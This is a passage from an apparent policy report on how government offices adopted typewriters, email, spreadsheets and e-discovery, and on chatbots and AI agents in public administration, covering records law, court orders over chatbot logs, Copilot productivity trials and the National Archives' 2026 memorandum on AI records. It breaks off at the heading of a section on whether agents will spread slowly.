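Conversations with chatbots are now evidence too. *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement and wanted users' conversations to show whether the chatbot reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that it had promised to erase these within 30 days. A second judge upheld the order in June, and the duty to keep new logs ended in September.

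The parties then disputed how many logs the publishers could see. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. It later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the matches. In November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and the second judge affirmed the order in January 2026. If OpenAI had chosen the search terms, the publishers, like the engineer, could not have seen what the search missed.

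As the first order shows, a court can override a chatbot company's promise to delete conversations, even in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with the agency using the chatbot. The order exempted business customers on some types of contract, so the terms an agency negotiates may decide whether the conversations it deletes are kept.

Judges have also started to decide whether such conversations are privileged. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff held that prosecutors could use documents that Bradley Heppner, a financier facing fraud charges, had made with the chatbot Claude while preparing his defence and later sent to his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that its maker's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users typed, and that Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude.

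In the same month, a federal judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT conversations of a woman who was suing her former employer without a lawyer. He treated the chatbot as a tool, like a word processor, and her notes as ordinary trial preparation. The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because the woman was acting as her own lawyer and Heppner was not. An official who asks a public chatbot how to answer a lawsuit, without instructions from the agency's lawyers, is closer to Heppner's position.

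## Which institutional features went with success

Lawyers using e-discovery learned to measure their mistakes, while most other users of office technology did not. One reason may be that a party to a lawsuit has an opponent who will pay lawyers to look for whatever the party's search missed. Offices that adopted typewriters, email and spreadsheets seldom had such an opponent. But e-discovery also had its own court rules and judges who insisted on answers, so opponents may be only part of the explanation.

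### How each technology scored

Email and e-discovery take two rows each because their results depended so much on how offices used them.

| Technology | Reorganised work | Findable record | Errors caught and someone answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typewriters and carbon copies | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Email that staff printed or filed by hand | Poor | Poor | Partial |
| Email that software captured | Partial | Good | Partial |
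| Spreadsheets | Good | Partial | Poor |
| E-discovery in lawsuits | Good | Partial | Good |
| E-discovery tools for freedom of information requests | Partial | Partial | Poor |

Offices with typewriters eventually dropped folding, briefing and hand copying, but most kept their press copies and registers for decades longer. Copies of letters generally survived, but finding them was harder because many agencies' files were still in disorder in the 1930s. A superior could trace a mistake if the office routinely checked and initialled letters, but some offices kept no copies.

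Filing email by hand added a step to the old routine without replacing any, and most messages never reached the files. Automatic capture removed that step, but paper remained elsewhere in the office. In the National Archives survey for 2024, 43% of agencies still ran some processes on paper, such as forms that needed an ink signature, and 46% of those agencies had no plans to change them. Some said the law required paper.

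Captured email scores well as a record because 87% of agencies said they could easily retrieve all or most of it when they needed it for their work. It is also excellent evidence of who knew what, as the Iran-Contra investigators found. But both email rows score only "partial" on the last test, because officials rarely have to answer for losing messages. In 2024 the National Archives handled 86 cases of unauthorised destruction, removal or loss of records of all kinds, at 47 agencies.

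Spreadsheets changed the work more than any of the other technologies because officials no longer needed programmers. Some steps disappeared as a result, including testing, so the same change explains both the best and the worst score in the row. Britain now makes named people responsible for its important models, but its rules don't cover most ordinary spreadsheets. The files usually survive, but among thousands of others that nobody has listed.

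In a lawsuit, technology-assisted review spares lawyers most of the reading, sampling gives a rough estimate of what the software missed, and a judge can punish a party that cheats. The record is still incomplete because a legal hold cannot preserve messages the office never captured. Staff who answer freedom of information requests often have the same software, but requesters can seldom test how well the staff searched.

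### Adoption times

The Agriculture Department ordered its first typewriter in 1878, but many offices were still making press copies in the 1930s, more than fifty years later. The White House had an email system in April 1985, and the deadline for keeping email electronically was December 2016, nearly 32 years later.

Those figures suggest that agencies have become faster, but the end points are different. The end date for press copying is when the last offices stopped, while 2016 was only the deadline for agencies to comply. Few agencies have reached Capstone's final step, transferring email to the National Archives. By the 2024 survey, only 12% of agencies that manage email under Capstone or their own schedules had transferred any, up from 5% a year earlier, and another 43% expected to do so in one to five years.

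Single offices make a fairer comparison. The Treasury began filing carbon copies of its replies with the letters they answered almost 17 years after it announced the end of hand copying. The White House took nine years to get from its first email system to an automatic archive, with a lawsuit in between. The British government reviewed the checks on its models 34 years after the first spreadsheet program went on sale, and an American judge first approved technology-assisted review 27 years after Blair and Maron measured how poorly lawyers searched. Offices usually bought the equipment quickly and spent most of these years working out how to copy, file or check things differently.

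### The seven features compared

| Feature | Typewriters and carbon copies | Email | Spreadsheets | E-discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled legal status | Late and poorly publicised | From 1993 | Ordinary documents in law | Federal rules from 2006 |
| Authority to destroy | From 1889, through lists sent to Congress | From 1995, before copies were reliable | Ordinary schedules | Legal holds suspend it |
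| Records officer with a say in procurement | No such post | None for PROFS; active in 29% of agencies in 2024 | No | Unclear |
| Automatic capture | Typing made the copy, clerks filed it | White House from 1994, most agencies from the mid-2010s, few text messages | Staff save files themselves | Depends on earlier capture |
| Enforceable penalties or outside plaintiffs | None in practice | Plaintiffs can attack bad rules but seldom breaches | Occasional | Strong in lawsuits, weak elsewhere |
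| Measured error rates | No | Self-assessments, partly checked | By researchers, rarely by agencies | By sampling |
| Executive follow-up | None after 1912 | A deadline and yearly reports | Britain, from 2013 | Judges do it |

### Legal status and permission to destroy

Legal doubts considerably slowed the adoption of carbon copies, because most departments thought a press copy was better evidence and the Taft Commission did little to correct them.

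However, settling the law removes a good excuse for keeping the old method but doesn't ensure that offices give it up. The 1993 rulings settled the status of email, yet in Baron's experience staff did very little of the required filing. Most agencies still don't use machine learning for information requests, although Judge Peck approved technology-assisted review in 2012.

Agencies also need permission to destroy records. Departments in the 1870s had none, and they filled their hallways with paper. Capstone would be far more expensive if agencies had to keep every junior employee's email forever. But authority to destroy is useful only after an agency has a copy it can trust. GRS 20 let agencies delete original emails without checking the copies, and the SEC wiped its chairman's phone when there was no copy. In the 2024 survey, 79% of agencies told the National Archives that they had internal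 controls to prevent staff from destroying temporary records too early, so about a fifth did not report having them.

### Records officers and purchasing

PROFS is the best argument for involving records officers in purchasing. The White House installed it without any archivist's help and then spent years defending it in court. The National Archives makes a similar argument from its 2024 survey. Only 27% of agencies said their permanent electronic records met the Archives' standards for transfer, and the Archives suspects that records staff had too little contact with the people who build and run computer systems. In 38% of agencies, records staff heard about new systems but had a limited role, and in eight agencies they had no role.

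The survey also contains contrary evidence. About 77% of agencies rated themselves low-risk on email, but records staff took an active part in systems work at only 29%, so at least 48% reached that rating without active records staff. Email may be an easy case, since many agencies now rent email services that include archiving. Software written for one agency doesn't include archiving by default, and a records officer would probably make more difference there.

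### What happened when capture stopped

Features usually arrived together, so it is hard to tell which one led to success. The White House is a rare exception. The records laws did not change when it let its automatic archive lapse in 2002 and 2003, and it had already lost a lawsuit over email. Messages still seemed to go missing, so losing the archive is by far the most likely explanation.

Carbon copies had a version of the same advantage, because typing a letter produced its copy, though somebody still had to file the sheet.

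Automatic capture can also hide manual work. Many agencies that use Capstone track by hand who holds the senior positions, often on a spreadsheet. In the 2024 survey, 45% did so. If nobody adds a new deputy to the list, the system may treat that person's email like everyone else's and delete it after seven years.

Captured records can also be hard to use, as lawyers found with White House email in the tobacco case, or wrong, as auditors keep finding with spreadsheets. There is strong evidence that automatic capture helps records survive, but only weak evidence that it has other benefits.

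### Plaintiffs, penalties and the spread of Capstone

The White House, which researchers had sued, had an automatic email archive about twenty years before most agencies. The timing makes the lawsuit the most likely reason. Outside pressure also worked in e-discovery, where opponents can demand samples and judges can impose sanctions. Requesters under the Freedom of Information Act usually can't demand samples or obtain sanctions, and few agencies use machine learning for their requests.

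Capstone was voluntary and the National Archives could not fine anyone, yet 71% of agencies reported using an approved Capstone schedule for email. Agencies had to meet the 2016 deadline whichever method they chose, and Capstone relieved busy people of a chore.

The lawsuits also influenced Capstone indirectly. Baron, who helped design it, had earlier worked on the 1994 archive that came out of the Armstrong case, and he learned part of the method from that litigation. Agencies that had never been sued then adopted Capstone.

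Penalties have a mixed record. The SEC's first large fines did not bring the whole brokerage industry into compliance, and a judge still faulted some of the Environmental Protection Agency's searches twelve years after its contempt case.

### Presidential backing without follow-up

President Taft gave his commission's recommendations more public support than most records reforms get, but nobody followed them up. Glenn considers the lack of follow-up one reason the commission had so little influence.

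Differences between departments partly support this view. The commission published detailed reports on only two departments, Justice and War, and the War Department reports covered six major bureaus. These were also the two departments that widely accepted its advice on filing by subject. The War Department and the Justice Department's central files also soon stopped press copying.

Detailed attention may explain why these departments succeeded, but they also had the most to gain. Handling a thousand outgoing letters cost $508 at Justice and $343 at the War Department, against $70 at the Post Office. The Navy also gave up press copies, although it had no published report of its own. Some changes came slowly or did not last. Most War Department offices did not adopt decimal filing until 1917, and Justice was still registering about 35% of its correspondence in the 1950s.

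The commission was also asking people to make a change that did not help them. Dropping the press copy saved the government money but left a chief clerk with less protection if a letter ended up in court. Capstone, by contrast, saved officials time, and its deadline came with yearly questionnaires. Follow-up seems to work best when the new method is also less trouble than the old one.

### Counting errors

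Only measuring recall, the share of relevant documents found, showed how much the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had missed. Recall measurements later helped persuade judges to accept technology-assisted review.

Panko's research on spreadsheet error rates has been available for years, but most offices went on building spreadsheets as before. The Taft Commission calculated the cost of briefing letters to the cent, with little more effect. In a lawsuit, however, a search is measured on the party's own documents, and the other side can use a bad result to ask for another search. Offices face no similar pressure from a published average for other people's spreadsheets.

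### Electric motors and the factory floor

Economic historians have studied a similar delay in factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how, between 1880 and 1930, manufacturers went from driving machines through shafts and belts, powered by steam engines and waterwheels, to putting an electric motor on each machine.

The first electric factories mostly kept the old arrangement. Under group drive, one motor turned a shaft that powered several machines, so the machines still had to stand along the shaft. Unit drive put a motor on each machine, so a factory could arrange its machines in the order of the work, on one floor, and stop one section without stopping the rest. The walls also no longer had to be strong enough to carry the shafts.

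According to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), electricity's share of the power in American factories rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, after about thirty years of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

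Factory owners had waited to rebuild because replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable. Similarly, a government office with a working index to its bound letter books had little reason to start again. But unlike a factory owner who rebuilt, a chief clerk who gave up press copies could not keep the savings.

David and Wright give the motors only part of the credit. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Higher wages gave firms good reason to organise labour better and to keep reliable workers. Reorganisation and new equipment went together in the 1920s, so there is some doubt about how much each contributed.

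### Police computers

Economists call two changes complementary when each makes the other more valuable. If computers and new working methods bring little separately but a lot together, a study that looks only at computers will find almost nothing. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) found that computers, reorganised workplaces and new products were complementary in firms. Computers raised the demand for skilled workers more in firms that had also reorganised. Their data followed computer use over time but described each firm's organisation at only one point, so they could not observe how that organisation changed.

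Public agencies have no profits to compare, but police forces at least record crimes and arrests. Garicano and Heaton's *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector* (2007) used a government survey that covered about 3,000 American police departments each time it ran between 1987 and 2003. The paper scored each department by the share of nine tasks, such as dispatching officers or storing arrest records, that it did with computers. The average rose from 11% to 64%.

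They then compared each department with itself over time, after removing changes that affected all departments in a given year. Moving from no computers to full use was associated with a police force roughly 6% to 9% larger, a higher share of technical support staff and more written policies, but not with a higher clearance rate, the share of reported crimes for which police make an arrest. Departments that used computers for record-keeping recorded about 10% more offences, but no clear increase in homicides or car thefts, which people nearly always report. Computers had probably made it easier to write up minor crimes, so an agency that starts keeping more complete records can look worse for a while.

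The results were different for departments that followed Compstat, which the New York police introduced in 1994. It combined computer maps of crime with regular meetings where commanders had to explain what they were doing about it. Garicano and Heaton looked for five elements: computer analysis of crime, problem-solving methods, use of results to set priorities and judge performance, responsibility by area, and better-educated officers. Departments with all five in at least half of the surveys from 1997 to 2003 had clearance rates 2.2 percentage points higher than others, a difference equal to about a tenth of the 22% average. No single element had a noticeable effect on clearance rates by itself.

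The estimate of 2.2 points is probably too high. The Compstat estimate rests only on comparisons between departments, and a well-run department may both adopt the package and solve more crimes. The survey answers were also questionable. The Little Rock police reported using a particular problem-solving method in 1997, 1999 and 2003, but not in 2000. The version that Garicano and Heaton published in 2010 reached the same overall conclusion. But *Police department investments in information technology systems*, a separate attempt to measure the benefits, found that even the best available data did not distinguish uses of the technology finely enough to give meaningful results.

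Still, the finding that computers alone brought no gain is fairly convincing, because it held across many versions of the analysis. It also fits the Treasury's carbon copies and the White House's printed email, where offices had new equipment but did not change their procedures.

### Why agencies bend technology to old rules

The political scientist Jane Fountain offers an explanation in *Building the Virtual State* (2001). In her theory of technology enactment, officials understand a technology through the rules and routines they already have and shape its use accordingly, rather than simply using it as its makers intended. Danziger (2004) adds that the outcome in each case also depends on the organisation and institutions around the officials. Two agencies could therefore buy the same software and end up with different systems.

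Fountain supports this with three case studies. According to Millerand's (2005) summary of the book in *Good Read*, they show that the main obstacles are organisational and institutional and have little to do with the technology. Print-and-file is a good example. Records staff knew how to manage paper, so they printed emails and filed them.

Three cases can show how this happens but not how often. A theory that expects agencies to adapt technology to their rules can explain nearly any disappointing result, but it is less useful for explaining when agencies change the rules instead. People outside the office forced the change in both cases where that happened. The White House changed its rules after losing in court, and NARA changed its rules when a government-wide deadline made filing by hand impractical.

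### How far four cases can go

Four technologies are too few to separate the effects of seven features, which can occur in 128 combinations. Capstone, for example, came with a schedule for destroying email, a deadline and annual reports, so no one can say how well it would have done with only one of these. The choice of cases is also biased toward failures, because a scandal or a lawsuit leaves a long public record, while an office that adopted the typewriter sensibly in 1895 may have left nothing worth writing about. Most of the evidence is American. Britain, which has different courts and archives, appears mainly for its spreadsheets and shared drives.

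The scores are also self-reported, which makes them less reliable. When the National Archives checked answers in the 2024 survey, it found that 92% of agencies had correctly said whether they had submitted a retention schedule. Of the agencies that reported transferring electronic records, 86% had done so, but only 53% of those that claimed approval to use Capstone for text and chat messages had it. Agencies seem to answer simple factual questions fairly well and questions about newer technology badly. An agency rated low-risk may still have flaws in its programme, and one rated high-risk may be new or tiny.

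The case for automatic capture holds up best against these doubts. Both the lapse at the White House and Britain's experience of filing by hand support it. This finding applies only to whether records survive, because capture does not make them accurate.

The next feature that went with success was an outsider who could test the result. Researchers forced the White House to change, opposing lawyers gave offices a reason to sample, and the National Archives found the mistaken Capstone claims only because it checked. The outsider needs access to evidence from the office itself, which is why requesters under the Freedom of Information Act have had much less influence than opponents in a lawsuit.

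Follow-up by someone with authority over the office probably matters too, although the comparison between Taft's departments is too muddled to prove it. The police study suggests that follow-up works as part of a wider change in how people do their jobs. Legal clarity and authority to destroy records look necessary for change but not sufficient, since several agencies had both and did not change. Measuring errors helped when somebody had to act on the result.

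The case for giving records officers a say in purchasing still rests mostly on common sense and the story of PROFS. The National Archives could test it by comparing how agencies with and without active records staff do on the answers it has checked.

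## Chatbots and AI agents in government offices, 2023 to 2026

Chatbots spread through government offices in about three years, far faster than typewriters or email did. In a survey of public employees in several countries, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), 68% said they had used generative AI at work. The true share could be lower, because people who use these tools may be more willing to answer questions about them. The paper contrasts AI with earlier technologies that governments introduced through large central programmes, because an employee can start using a chatbot alone. But employees also adopted spreadsheets on their own, and offices ended up with thousands of files that nobody had checked.

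AI agents are at a much earlier stage. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* still described them in June 2026 as in their infancy in government.

### What the official lists count

US agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses, 105% more than the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% increase because it starts from about 2,130 uses in 2024, while GovExec starts from 1,757.

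Even the lower figure overstates the change. NASA's list of AI uses grew from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the total rise. The agency told FedScoop that it had begun reporting research projects and had not changed much in practice (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

Many of the uses are also not in regular operation. About half, 1,818, were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses whose stage it could identify were pilots or had not started, and FedScoop reports that agencies had retired another 9%. That leaves roughly a third in regular operation.

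The inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and is a poor guide to general chatbots. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, let agencies report commercial products in consolidated form because listing every instance would not be feasible. So a model that one laboratory is testing counts as one use, while a chatbot open to a whole department may appear only in a separate list.

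Other figures better show how common chatbots are. Eric Ueland, an OMB official, said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot in 2025. Another official counted over 3.4 million users across government in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. That is more than the civilian workforce, so the total must include the military or count some people more than once.

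Agencies get many of these chatbots through government-wide deals with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These deals can end abruptly. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software, which appeared 25 times in the 2025 inventory. When that happens, an agency has to retrieve any conversations it needs from the company's servers before it loses access.

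### Agents that act and agents that file

Most of the uses in the inventory summarise text, answer questions or find patterns in data, but a few go further. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs lists a security tool that detects unusual behaviour and, judging by its name, also does "Automated Enforcement".

Baron and Wilczek collected announcements of agent projects up to the start of 2026. The Internal Revenue Service had begun using Agentforce, an agent product from Salesforce, in several divisions while cutting staff. The Food and Drug Administration offered its employees agents for tasks such as managing meetings and reviewing products before they go on sale, and planned a two-month contest for staff to build their own. The Defense Department hired AI companies to develop agents for national security work. Estonia's government is upgrading a chatbot called Bürokratt so that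 it can search public databases to answer citizens' questions. Its developers hope that it will eventually coordinate the agents of different ministries.

These announcements are better evidence of intentions than of results. No study seems to have measured yet how agents affect the speed or accuracy of government office work.

Records offices also have plans for agents. J.D. Smith, of the Pentagon office that runs services for the Secretary's staff, described his plans in Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records*. One kind of agent would go through existing files, decide which are records, file them under the retention schedule, carry out legal holds and add missing details such as dates. Another would monitor a document as an employee wrote it. If the document looked like an international agreement, the agent would show a list of likely file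 numbers for the employee to click on.

The pop-up box resembles the National Security Council's 1992 labelling program. Suggesting the label should reduce careless mistakes, but a user with something to hide could still choose the wrong one. Agents that file by themselves would remove that weakness, but if an agent mistook one kind of permanent record for a temporary one, it would probably do so throughout the office. Adding missing details is also risky, because the White House email case depended on who had received a message and when. An agent's guess at a missing date should therefore be marked as a guess.

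The State Department's declassification work has gone further than these plans. Timothy Kootz, a senior department official, said AI tools already review diplomatic cables for release faster and more consistently than a human team. He expects the number of cables to grow fivefold in the coming years and sees no other way to keep up. But he spoke on a panel sponsored by Casepoint, which sells software for this kind of work, and the published account includes no error rates.

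Error rates matter here because one kind of mistake is easier to notice than the other. Releasing a cable that names a secret source could cause an outcry, while a harmless cable that the software wrongly withholds looks like any other closed document. The department could estimate both error rates by having experienced reviewers check a sample of the software's decisions, as lawyers do in technology-assisted review.

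### Twenty-six minutes a day

Britain has the best-known measurements of what chatbots do for office workers. From the end of September to December 2024, twelve government organisations gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chatbot built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

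The 26 minutes came from a survey near the end of the trial. Users chose a range for the time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers. They did not time anyone's work or compare the users with colleagues who had no Copilot.

Only 7,115 people answered, and they were probably more enthusiastic than the rest. Just 2% of them had never used the tool, whereas Microsoft's data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The result depends heavily on who replied. Under the overly pessimistic assumption that everyone who did not answer had saved nothing, the average would have been about 9 minutes. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament (2025) nevertheless called the method robust.

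A similar British trial of AI coding assistants produced a larger estimate of 56 minutes saved a day. Its evaluators warned that optimism might have led users to overestimate their savings, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 employees without the tool. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports a saving of 19 minutes a day. The comparison group makes this estimate more credible, but the evaluation relied on self-reports and covered central office staff, not those who deal with the public.

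### The business department's diaries

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the 26-minute trial and ran its own, more careful evaluation. It asked its 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week in November 2024, and analysed 300 of the diaries. For each task, users recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it.

The analysts then corrected for cases where people threw away what Copilot produced or did a task only because they had Copilot. They counted the time spent in both cases as a loss. For example, they recorded a half-hour loss for an official who spent half an hour making a picture for a talk that would otherwise have had none.

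| Task | Hours saved, as reported | Hours saved, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The department also watched people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, against nearly 42 for the others. They made slides almost eight minutes faster but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored full marks. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis in Excel, although people had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved time on it. Eleven people are too few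 to settle anything, but the gap between what users believed and what observers saw is similar to that of the BART lawyers, who wrongly thought they had found most of the evidence.

Microsoft's data also make it hard to believe that licence holders in this department saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The average licence holder used Copilot 72 times in 63 working days, so each use would have had to save about 23 minutes.

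*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) found no robust evidence that the time people saved made the department more productive. Productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, so this is weak evidence that there was no gain. Some users spent the saved time on more demanding work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. Six colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in the people who had it.

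All these trials ended by March 2025, and the models have improved greatly since, so a repeat would probably find larger savings, especially on spreadsheets and slides. But the trials mostly gave individuals a new tool without changing their procedures. One user with dyslexia had gained confidence from Copilot but said it was "not going to change how I do my work". The study of police computers also found no clear gain in clearance rates from equipment alone.

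### Federal rules for risky uses

The main federal rules on AI are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI. M-25-21 requires each agency to have a chief AI officer and sets extra requirements for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision that seriously affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the systems.

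The 2025 inventory lists 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. Brookings found that more than 85% of those already in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risk. Some of this may be a failure to fill in the form rather than a failure to manage risk, but outsiders cannot tell.

The phrase "principal basis" also gives agencies room to avoid the rules. If an agent gathers a claimant's documents and recommends refusal, and an official approves the recommendation after a few seconds, the agency can argue that the official's judgment was the basis for the decision. According to Brookings, 32 uses that counted as risky under the Biden administration's rules lost that status in 2025, including tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. Agencies cited the "principal basis" test in more than half of these cases. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist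 who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all.

*NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Shakir, 2025), written by the National Archives' chief AI officer, requires employees to review everything the approved chatbot produces and forbids them to give it sensitive personal data. Only the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a high-impact system, and the officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Reviewing everything is practical when an employee asks for a draft, but much less so when an agent takes dozens of steps on its own.

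In spring 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued guidance specifically for AI agents with the National Security Agency and international partners, according to Global Policy Watch. It advises organisations on adopting systems of one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret and reason. Because this is security advice, a government agency still has to look elsewhere to work out which of an agent's actions it must document.

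### When a chatbot's answer becomes a record

The National Archives sent agencies its memorandum on AI and records on 21 August 2026. Its central rule is that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. The answer depends on whether the agency relied on the material in a decision, used it for official business, shared it, put it into an agency system, controlled it, or needs it for legal or business reasons. These are the memorandum's main examples:

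| Material | Probably a record | Probably not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system and shared or used officially | Kept for the user's convenience |
| Answers | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Research results that nobody used |
| Meeting summaries | Circulated, or the official account of the meeting | Notes for the user's own memory |
| Software | Written or significantly modified for the agency | Commercial products such as ChatGPT |
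| Training data | Copies of the agency's own records | Data that the agency must return to a vendor |

Text held only on a chatbot company's servers does not necessarily count as "received" by the agency unless someone downloads it or the agency captures it another way.

Suppose a caseworker asks a chatbot to summarise a 60-page appeal, reads only the summary and refuses the claim. The summary is probably a record even if she closes the window without saving it, because she relied on it for a decision and the law covers what an agency should keep as well as what it does keep. But she might reasonably think otherwise, since the memorandum's examples of records are answers that someone has already saved in an agency system. As with email in the 1990s, keeping the record depends on an employee recognising it and taking the trouble to file it.

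The National Archives has good reason to be selective, because employees ask chatbots thousands of trivial questions and nobody expects an agency to archive every internet search. In one of the memorandum's two scenarios, an employee researches a paper with an AI tool, then changes the subject and never uses or shares the answers, so keeping them would help nobody.

Records made with AI follow the ordinary retention schedules. If a chatbot drafts an email, the schedule for email applies, and an agency may destroy an intermediate draft as soon as the next version exists. A refusal letter may therefore survive with no record of which sentences the chatbot wrote. Agencies have never kept most drafts, and whoever signs the letter is responsible for it. But if the letter cites a rule that does not exist, an investigator trying to prevent more such letters will want to know whether the rule came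 from the official or the software.

### Audit trails and missing schedules

An audit trail is a log of what a user or system did and when. The National Archives treats it as a personal file if an employee keeps it only as a reminder. An agency may also log everything its employees do with AI, and retaining that log does not by itself make it a federal record. But if a security office suspects an employee of misusing resources and copies that person's AI log into an investigation file, the log becomes a record.

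An agency can delete something that is not a record without an approved schedule. Records law therefore protects the log only after somebody has become suspicious. If an agency deletes its logs after 30 days and a complaint arrives on day 40, the evidence is gone and nobody has broken the Federal Records Act. A legal hold or a security rule might have required the agency to keep the log, but the memorandum does not cover security or e-discovery.

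Logs may also record too little. During the British Copilot trial, some users tried agents that answered questions from a folder of documents. The agents struggled to identify exactly which documents they had used, whereas each of Captain Ainsworth's index cards could be traced to its source.

The National Archives acknowledges that its general records schedules do not cover agencies' policy documents on AI or data that an agency keeps only to train AI. It is considering adding both, and agencies can submit their own schedules in the meantime. Until the National Archives approves one, an agency that copies millions of case files to train a model may have to keep the copies long after it has finished with them.

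An agency must keep the code of a model it built itself, but a commercial chatbot is not a record. Companies regularly replace old versions, so an agency that wants to rerun a disputed question two years later may find that the model is no longer available.

The memorandum begins with five common uses of AI: research, summarising documents, preparing first drafts, summarising meetings, and revising documents. In each, a person prompts a platform and receives a response. None involves an agent that sends a letter or changes a file by itself. The National Archives may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

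### Officials' conversations with chatbots

Journalists have started requesting officials' chatbot logs. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published ChatGPT conversations it had obtained under Britain's freedom of information law. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had held them in his official role, asking why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. His department had refused an earlier request for his whole ChatGPT history because it included personal as well as official use, but released the official part when the magazine narrowed its request.

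That August two public broadcasters in Washington State, Cascade PBS and KNKX, reported on thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. Officials had used the chatbot for emails to residents, grant applications and policy documents. Washington's public records law covers almost any writing about the conduct of government that an agency has prepared, used or kept, a much broader definition of a record than the federal one.

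Under the American memorandum, Kyle's question about podcasts would probably not be a record unless he had acted on the answer. A requester might still be able to obtain it, because courts apply a separate test to decide what the Freedom of Information Act covers. Judges in private lawsuits have also ordered chatbot companies to hand over logs, regardless of whether an agency would consider them records.

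Publishing the logs shows the public how officials arrived at their wording, which letters and final reports seldom do. It may also discourage officials from asking basic questions, or lead them to ask on personal accounts, where the office cannot keep a record. The British compromise of releasing official conversations and withholding private ones seems reasonable, but it works only if officials keep the two separate.

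### An agent for every information request

Baron and Wilczek propose using agents to help the public get records. Under the Freedom of Information Act, agencies already appoint liaisons to resolve disputes with requesters, but there are far too few of them to follow every case. The government's backlog of requests tripled from 71,790 in 2012 to 222,328 in 2024. Baron and Wilczek imagine an AI liaison for each request, which would work roughly as follows:

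1. It discusses the request with the person who made it and settles dates, subjects and offices to search.
2. It searches the agency's files and reports how much it has found.
3. It checks the documents for material that the law allows the agency to withhold.
4. It shows the requester samples, explains any deletions and adjusts the search.
5. It sends the documents with a letter describing how it searched and how to appeal.

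Baron and Wilczek knew of no agency that had put AI agents into this process. The third step is the hardest, because since 2016 an agency that wants to withhold a document has had to show that releasing it would cause foreseeable harm, even when an exemption applies. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that general explanations are not enough. Baron and Wilczek concede that today's AI may not have the contextual knowledge to make that judgment.

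They expect critics to object that nobody can see how the software decides. They reply that the present system is hardly transparent either, since requesters wait years and then get thin explanations, and that in hundreds of reported court decisions on technology-assisted review, the parties rarely asked for a hearing on whether the software was fair. They want people to audit the whole process even if nobody checks each request, and agencies to require audit logs when buying these systems.

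The comparison with lawsuits is less reassuring than they suggest, because litigants can negotiate over how to test the software. The AI liaison would show requesters samples of what it had found, which would help them challenge deletions but give them little idea of what it had missed. An agency could fix this by sampling the rejected documents and giving the requester an estimate of the share of relevant documents the search found.

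## Does this history predict what will happen with AI agents?

Typewriters, email and spreadsheets left the decisions to officials. An AI agent can refuse a claim, write the letter and close the file without human involvement. People who study AI disagree about how much this weakens the comparison with earlier office technology. They disagree mainly about how fast institutions will hand over decisions and whether anyone will be able to check the results.

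### The argument that agents will spread slowly

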